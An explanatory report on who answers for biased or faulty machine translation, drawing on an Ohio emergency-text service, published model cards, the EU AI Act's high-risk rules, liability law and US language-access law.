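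Users also need to know when and how a machine has translated their words. *LLMs in the Real World* (Court, Downing and Elsner, 2026) describes a visit to an emergency call centre in Ohio that had begun to accept text messages in 55 languages. The dispatcher sees the original message and an English translation, but usually cannot read the original. The sender sees neither the translation nor the language the software detected, and gets no notice that a machine is translating.

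Two colleagues who tried the service in their own languages both ran into trouble. The system handles only Modern Standard Arabic, which people seldom use in text messages. It recognises Nepali only in the Devanagari script, while most local Nepali speakers text in the Latin alphabet. The colleagues tested it informally during a visit, so their results don't show how often messages fail. But if the software mistook the language, a Nepali speaker would get no warning and the dispatcher might see only nonsense.

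Court and colleagues recommend showing both the person texting and the dispatcher the translation and the detected language. People who text in Nepali are more likely to know some English than the dispatcher is to know Nepali, so they have a better chance of spotting a mistake. Long disclaimers could slow down an emergency response, a reasonable worry that nobody at the centre had tested. A short reply such as "Nepali detected", with the English text below it, should take seconds to read. Court and colleagues also want formal consent to machine translation, but asking for it would take longer and seems better suited to a clinic than to an emergency.

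Back-translation protects users less than it appears to. Carpuat and colleagues describe an experiment in which it made users more confident in their translations without improving the translations. It did help users in Ki and colleagues' study, but it hides choices such as the masculine *der Arzt* for "doctor". Showing a second system's translation could reveal such choices, but only if the two translations differ there.

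Uncertainty warnings have a similar weakness. Carpuat and colleagues summarise a study in which quality estimation generally helped physicians judge when to rely on a translation, but missed the most clinically severe errors. A doctor who gets used to warnings may assume that a translation without one is safe. Warnings and cultural notes should also stay outside the translated text, so that readers don't mistake them for the author's words. Readers could have made that mistake with the notes that some LLMs added to Swiss court rulings.

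### Testing and disclosure at release

Te Hiku refused to release its speech software while the *wh* fault remained, even though the overall error rate had improved. It would have tolerated another new fault, a confusion between *ko* and *kua*, because either word could be grammatical in the affected sentences. Five to seven people, including two or three language specialists, review each version to make such judgments. A company that supports 100 languages would need a few hundred specialists to do the same, which would be expensive but possible for the largest developers.

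Publishing results for each language at least lets others find the weak spots. Google's page for the largest TranslateGemma model, *translategemma-27b-it*, gives the human evaluation results as a single average of 5.86 across ten language pairs, where lower is better. The technical report gives all ten scores. The original Gemma 3 model averaged 6.43, so the new model is better overall, but its score for Japanese into English got worse, from 11.6 to 13.4. The report attributes this to mistranslated names. Someone who wanted to translate Japanese witness statements would learn this from the report but not from the model page.

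The page is even less informative about bias. Google writes that it tested for representational harms, including stereotyping, and saw "major improvements" over earlier Gemma models, but it gives no figures. It describes the tests as covering text and image prompts in general, so it is unclear whether they included translations. The page has no results for gender, dialect or cultural sensitivity. Google sensibly encourages others to keep monitoring the model for bias, but they would have to start without a baseline.

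Google DeepMind's newer *Gemini 3.5 Audio (Live Translate, Transcribe, Transcribe Live)* (2026) is more specific in one respect. It warns that live translation can have trouble detecting the language when speakers have non-native accents, switch languages quickly or use one of several similar languages. A hospital could use this warning to identify patients whose language the system may fail to detect. However, the card gives no failure rate and does not identify which accents cause the most trouble, so the hospital could not use it to decide whether the risk is acceptable.

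Moorkens and Jannet point out that the EU's AI Act requires developers to examine training data for bias only in high-risk systems, a category that does not currently include LLMs used for translation. Court and colleagues would make a model card, a standard document on a model's performance and limits, compulsory for all translation software. The card would distinguish approved uses from others, as a medicine label does, and report accuracy for each language pair under realistic conditions. The staff at the Ohio centre had received no evaluation data from their supplier.

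Small projects can state their limits more plainly than large ones. The Nheengatu developers describe their system as support for reading and writing, "never official translation". They also disclose that they had not yet analysed any ratings by speakers, which a reader needs to know before trusting the system with anything important.

Finally, people need a way to report a bad translation. Court and colleagues include a simple complaints process in their minimum requirements, along with the option to switch to a human interpreter at any point, but they do not test either. An ordinary feedback button would miss many of the people affected, because the sender of a message often cannot read the translation and the recipient may not know that software produced it. A label on the translated message, with a link for reporting problems, would reach the recipient as well.

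To investigate a complaint, developers also need the original text and its translation. Microsoft records some text and speech from its free translation products to improve the service, but keeps no record of what customers send through its "no trace" services. Keeping no record is better for a patient's privacy, but Microsoft could not look up a faulty translation afterwards. A complaints form would therefore have to let people attach both texts.

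## Who is answerable for a biased or offensive translation

A complaints form helps only if somebody has to act on the complaint. Suppose a hospital in Munich uses a translation service to read Dr Novak's English job reference, and the German version calls her *Kollege*, a male colleague. A recruiter notices the mismatch with the rest of her application, suspects the letter is about someone else, and rejects her. The company that trained the model, the firm that built the service, the hospital and the recruiter could each say that one of the others was responsible, and they might not all mean the same thing by "responsible".

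### Four kinds of responsibility

Moorkens and Jannet distinguish four kinds of responsibility, drawing on a book about computing ethics by Wanbil Lee. Role responsibility comes with a position, such as parent or employee, so the recruiter has to treat applicants fairly whatever software the hospital uses. Causal responsibility means that someone's action or failure to act led to a bad outcome, perhaps through carelessness. Here the developer is causally responsible, and so is the recruiter, who could have phoned Dr Novak. Blameworthiness also requires that the person broke an established norm or an instruction. The recruiter would be to blame if the hospital had told staff to raise any discrepancy with the applicant. Liability is a legal duty to pay compensation.

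A person can have one kind of responsibility without another. In 2015, a developer whose system translated every doctor as a man helped to cause harm, but there was hardly any norm that developers should test for gender errors. WinoMT, the standard test for these errors, has been available since 2019, so a developer who releases an untested system today is more clearly to blame. The software is also part of the cause, but even people who think a machine could be a moral agent would not expect it to hold a post or pay damages.

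Kimera and colleagues suggest that humans carry up to 80% of the responsibility, as if responsibility were a fixed amount to share out. Compensation can be divided this way because the victim should receive it only once, but blame can't. If the developer could have prevented the error with a test, and the recruiter could have made it harmless with a phone call, each is fully to blame for their own omission.

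### The argument for holding developers responsible

The case against developers might run as follows:

1. Developers shape what a translation system writes.
2. They can foresee that its output will be biased.
3. They can reduce the bias at reasonable cost.
4. Anyone who shapes an outcome, can foresee harm from it and can reduce that harm at reasonable cost is answerable for failing to do so.
5. So developers are answerable for biased translations.

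Few people would reject the fourth premise, which we apply to carmakers and landlords too. It also leaves open whether others are answerable, so the conclusion doesn't excuse a careless hospital. The other three premises are more open to dispute.

Moorkens and Jannet describe the "problem of many hands", in which so many people contribute to a product that nobody can identify a single culprit. Thousands of strangers wrote the web pages from which a system learned to use a word like *Kollege*, German for a male colleague. Annotators rated sample translations, and another company may have built the quality score that the developer used to filter its data. Moorkens and Jannet add that it is difficult to prove why a "black box" system produced a particular output.

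This is a good reason not to blame an individual engineer. It is a weaker defence for the company, which took on the job of combining these contributions and decided when the result was good enough to sell. A developer can also change the output without tracing a bias to its origin. Google, for example, began showing feminine and masculine translations side by side without finding out which web pages had biased its system toward one of them.

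The objection is stronger when the people who contributed to a model work for different companies. TowerPlus, a translation model that one team built from Google's Gemma 2, defaulted to masculine forms even more often than Gemma 2 did. Google is answerable for releasing a model with a strong masculine default, but the increase came from the later training, and only the team that did this training could have tested for it before release.

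The developer of a general-purpose LLM can predict a pattern of bias even without knowing whether a given customer will use the model for menus or asylum interviews. A model that translates nine in ten doctors as male will probably do so in both. The consequences are harder to predict, because they depend on who reads the translation and what they do next.

Even so, some uses are easy to foresee, including those in health and social care that the British survey found. Apple's terms for its translation app warn people not to rely on it where they could be harmed, or to diagnose or treat a medical condition. A company that writes such a warning has evidently thought of these uses. It cannot foresee details such as which alphabet the immigrants in one city use for text messages, but the deployer (the organisation that puts the system into service) can find that out by asking them.

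**Can they reduce it at reasonable cost?** In 1947, the US judge Learned Hand expressed reasonable cost as a formula. Someone is negligent if they leave out a precaution whose burden *B* is smaller than the probability of harm *P* multiplied by the size of the loss *L*:

B < P × L

Suppose, using invented figures, that an emergency service receives 200 translated texts a year, and that showing senders which language the software has detected would cost $10,000 a year. If one text in 1,000 would otherwise lead to a delay that does $500,000 of harm, the expected annual loss is 200 × 0.001 × $500,000 = $100,000, and omitting the precaution is negligent. If the rate is one in 20,000, the expected loss is only $5,000, and omitting it is not negligent. Applying the formula therefore requires knowing how often the translations fail, and a developer shouldn't be able to avoid a finding of negligence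 by never measuring this.

The formula is also hard to apply to harms with no obvious price, such as being wrongly described as a man. Still, scoring a few hundred pairs of sentences that differ only in gender takes little effort, whereas covering four Igala dialects well would be a lot of work for a small team. That team could reasonably release an imperfect system, but it would have no excuse for hiding the weakness, since a one-sentence warning takes almost no effort to add.

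### When users ignore the warning

Developers may reply that they warned people. In December 2018, a police officer in Pennsylvania stopped a Spanish-speaking driver and questioned him through Google Translate. Some answers came out as nonsense, including a remark about a bear and a suitcase. The officer had a Spanish consent form in his car, but he used the app to ask whether he could "see" the luggage, and found marijuana. Two courts held that the prosecution could not use the evidence, partly because they doubted whether the driver had understood what he was agreeing to.

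The officer deserves most of the blame because he could see that the app was failing and had a better option available. But no warning from Google would have protected the driver, who had neither chosen the app nor accepted its terms. A warning transfers responsibility to someone only if it reaches them in time and they can act on it. "Translations may contain errors" doesn't help a person who speaks only one of the two languages, because they can't tell which translations to doubt.

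Moorkens and Jannet cite the 1979 final report of a US commission on copyright, which held that the author "is the one who employs the computer". They read it as placing liability for harm on the user. But the commission was concerned with who owns a work, not who should be liable for harm it causes. The rule would also be hard to apply to the driver in Pennsylvania, who took part in a translated conversation without employing anything.

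Professional translators who correct machine output are users as well, and they can normally be expected to catch a wrong *Kollege*. Moorkens and Jannet make an exception for text that the translation software has greyed out and the translator cannot edit. It would be unfair to apply FIT's rule of "sole responsibility" to a sentence she could not change. They also mention a proposal by Porsdam Mann and others to disclose in detail what the person and the AI each contributed. Without such disclosure, a workplace may credit the software for good results and blame the human checker for bad ones.

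### The emergency texts in Ohio

The emergency call centre that Court and colleagues visited in September 2025 shows how responsibility can fall between organisations. Its text service began in English in 2019, for deaf people and others who could not safely speak. A software company later added automatic translation through Microsoft's Azure service. According to the centre's staff, Microsoft gives no access to the model or its training data, and the software company had provided no evaluation data.

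The advertised total of 55 languages is a poor measure of who can use the service. Press coverage didn't list the languages, so Court and colleagues had to ask the centre for the list. Some of the county's most widely spoken languages were missing from it. Messages in non-Latin scripts get through only on the AT&T phone network, so a Nepali speaker needs both a Devanagari keyboard and an AT&T contract. The colleague who tested the Nepali service wasn't sure how to use such a keyboard and couldn't find all the symbols he needed. Arabic speakers face the same network restriction, as well as the limit to formal Arabic.

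The service could even make things worse for some people. Callers can already speak to a dispatcher through a human interpreter, and did so in about 4,000 of the centre's 670,000 calls in 2024. Dispatchers prefer calls because they can hear distress and background noise. But a local news report told residents that they could text "instead of relying on language interpreters", which the centre did not intend. Court and colleagues observe that people often compare machine translation with no help at all, when the proper comparison is with a qualified interpreter.

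They take care not to blame anyone at the centre, and they do not divide the duties among the parties. The table shows a possible division, drawn largely from their recommendations and based on what each party controls.

| Party | What it controls | What it should do |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, as the model's developer | The model and the tests run on it | Publish accuracy for each language, variety and script, and state which uses it has not tested |
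| The software company | The screens, the sales material and the choice of model | Test realistic emergency texts before selling the service, and show senders the detected language and the translation |
| The call centre | Dispatchers and access to real messages | Have interpreters check samples, plan for failures, and move people to an interpreted call where it is safe |
| The city | Money, purchasing rules and publicity | Refuse to buy without evaluation data, pay for interpreters, and tell residents which languages and scripts work |

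Suppose a woman texts *Mero ghar ma aago lagyo* ("My house is on fire") in Latin letters, and the software misidentifies the language and shows the dispatcher nonsense. The city and its call centre would have role responsibility, because answering emergencies is their job and they can't transfer it by contract. The software company would share causal responsibility and would be hard to excuse. It can no longer plead ignorance, because its representative was present when the testers ran into these problems. The centre's staff can't plead ignorance either, although they had little guidance. Ohio has a detailed policy on how state bodies should buy and govern AI, but the city's departments had no equivalent.

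How much blame Microsoft deserves would depend on what it had told the software company about Nepali. The woman would deserve none, because nothing on her phone indicated that software was translating her message, and so she had no reason to try another script or call instead.

These findings come from a site visit, not from measured error rates, and Court and colleagues describe no emergency in which a translation failed. The service was too new for statistics, and they were still not certain which kind of model it used. The visit is good evidence that safeguards were missing, since anyone could confirm this by looking at the screens, but it cannot show how dangerous the service is. The centre could not show this either, since nobody was evaluating whether the tool achieved its stated purpose of shortening response times.

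### Which translations count as high-risk in the EU

The main duties in the EU's AI Act concern "high-risk" systems. Apart from safety-related products, a system is high-risk if its provider (roughly, the developer) intends it for a use listed in Annex III. The list covers eight areas, including policing, migration and the courts. It does not include translation in general, but translation can be part of a listed use, such as examining an asylum claim.

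For such cases the Act has an exemption, which includes systems that only prepare for a decision. Its preamble, as quoted in ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 53 Supplementing human activity and pattern recognition*, gives "translation of initial documents" as an example. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply this to particular uses:

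| Use | Classification in the draft |
|---|---|
| Translating the transcript of an asylum interview for the file | A listed use, but exempt as preparatory |
| Translating material in a police investigation | Does not count as evaluating evidence, so not high-risk on that ground |
| Transcribing emergency calls and picking out keywords, without ranking the calls | Not high-risk |
| Inferring an asylum seeker's likely origin from recorded speech | High-risk |
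| One assistant that translates asylum interviews and also flags contradictions in them | High-risk as a whole |

The draft doesn't mention translating emergency texts. By analogy with transcription, a European version of the Ohio service would probably not be high-risk either, unless it also judged how urgent each message was.

The exemption for asylum interviews assumes that a translation has very little influence on the decision that follows. That is doubtful, given news reports that officials rejected asylum claims after a translation had changed "I" to "we". The draft withdraws the exemption from a system that goes further, for example by "introducing elements not contained in the applicant's statements". A translation that changes "I" to "we" does this, as does one that gives an unnamed friend a gender. But classification depends on what the provider intends the system to do, so unintended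 errors do not affect it. The provider also decides whether the exemption applies. An asylum authority that wants better protection would therefore do well to write it into the contract.

These classifications could still change, because the Commission published the guidelines in May 2026 as a draft for comment. According to the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026), they are not binding in any case, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority. The duties are not yet in force either. The EU has postponed their application to Annex III systems from August 2, 2026, to December 2, 2027, according to *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick.

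### What the EU requires on bias

Once the duties apply, Article 10 will require providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that are likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights, or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits. Providers will also have to take steps to detect, prevent and correct these biases. A speech tool's tendency to infer the wrong origin for speakers of one dialect could easily be such a bias. Translating every Ghanaian soup as "soup" may be a bias in the ordinary sense, but Article 10 would not cover it. Nor does the article apply to a system that translates asylum interviews under the exemption, even if the system often refers to women as men.

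The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, recognises that bias can also arise from what deployers do, and in systems that are not high-risk. It therefore allows, but does not require, developers and deployers of these systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or religion, to detect and correct bias, under strict safeguards and only where strictly necessary. The permission will make little difference to tests on written sentences, because researchers can invent people with names like Mehmet and Michael without using anyone's data. It could help more with speech translation, where developers need recordings from real people of known backgrounds to find out whom a system serves badly.

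The same regulation weakened a duty that does apply to ordinary translation tools. Providers and deployers of any AI system previously had to *ensure* that their staff understood AI well enough, but now they have to take measures to support this understanding. A hospital that uses a translation app would still have to act, for example by teaching recruiters that a gendered word in a translated reference may be the software's guess.

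### Getting compensation

None of these rules provides compensation for Dr Novak. In 2022, the Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have made it easier for victims to prove that an AI system caused their harm. According to Moorkens and Jannet, the Commission withdrew it in October 2025. Dr Novak would have to rely on national law, and would probably have to show that the developer was at fault and that she did not get the job because of the word *Kollege*. This would be difficult because she cannot inspect the model or know what the recruiter was thinking.

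The EU's revised Product Liability Directive makes it easier for victims to claim, because it treats software as a product and doesn't require them to prove that the manufacturer of a defective product was careless. It is due to apply to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026. However, it covers injury, damage to property and loss of data. A patient who took the wrong dose because of a mistranslated label might have a claim, but a lost job or an insult would not be enough.

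### Language access in the United States

American law instead sets out what public services owe to people with limited English. Court and colleagues list several laws that oblige emergency services to provide language access, among them "Title IV" of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. This looks like a slip for Title VI. Title IV covers the desegregation of public schools, while Title VI forbids discrimination based on race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money. In *Lau v. Nichols* (1974), the Supreme Court applied Title VI to a school district that had given many Chinese-speaking pupils no help with English.

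Title VI binds the organisation that receives the money, such as a city or a hospital, not the company that sold it the software. It is also hard for individuals to enforce. In *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), a case about English-only driving tests in Alabama, the Supreme Court held that private individuals can sue under Title VI only for intentional discrimination. The woman whose house is on fire could show that the service worked worse for Nepali speakers, but nobody had intended it to. Federal agencies can apply pressure by attaching conditions to funding, but in March 2025 President Trump revoked a 2000 executive order that had required them to issue guidance on language access, though the statute did not change.

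Health care has a more specific rule. Regulations that the US health department issued in 2024 under the Affordable Care Act require a qualified human translator to review a machine translation when the text is critical to a patient's rights, benefits or access to care, when accuracy is essential, or when the original contains complex, non-literal or technical language. Discharge instructions and consent forms would nearly always qualify. The duty falls on the hospital or insurer, which at least knows what the text is for. A reviewer who compares the translation with the original could also catch a wrong *she* or an insulting word, which a general warning about errors would not do. But for a language such as Igala, the hospital may not find a reviewer before the patient goes home.
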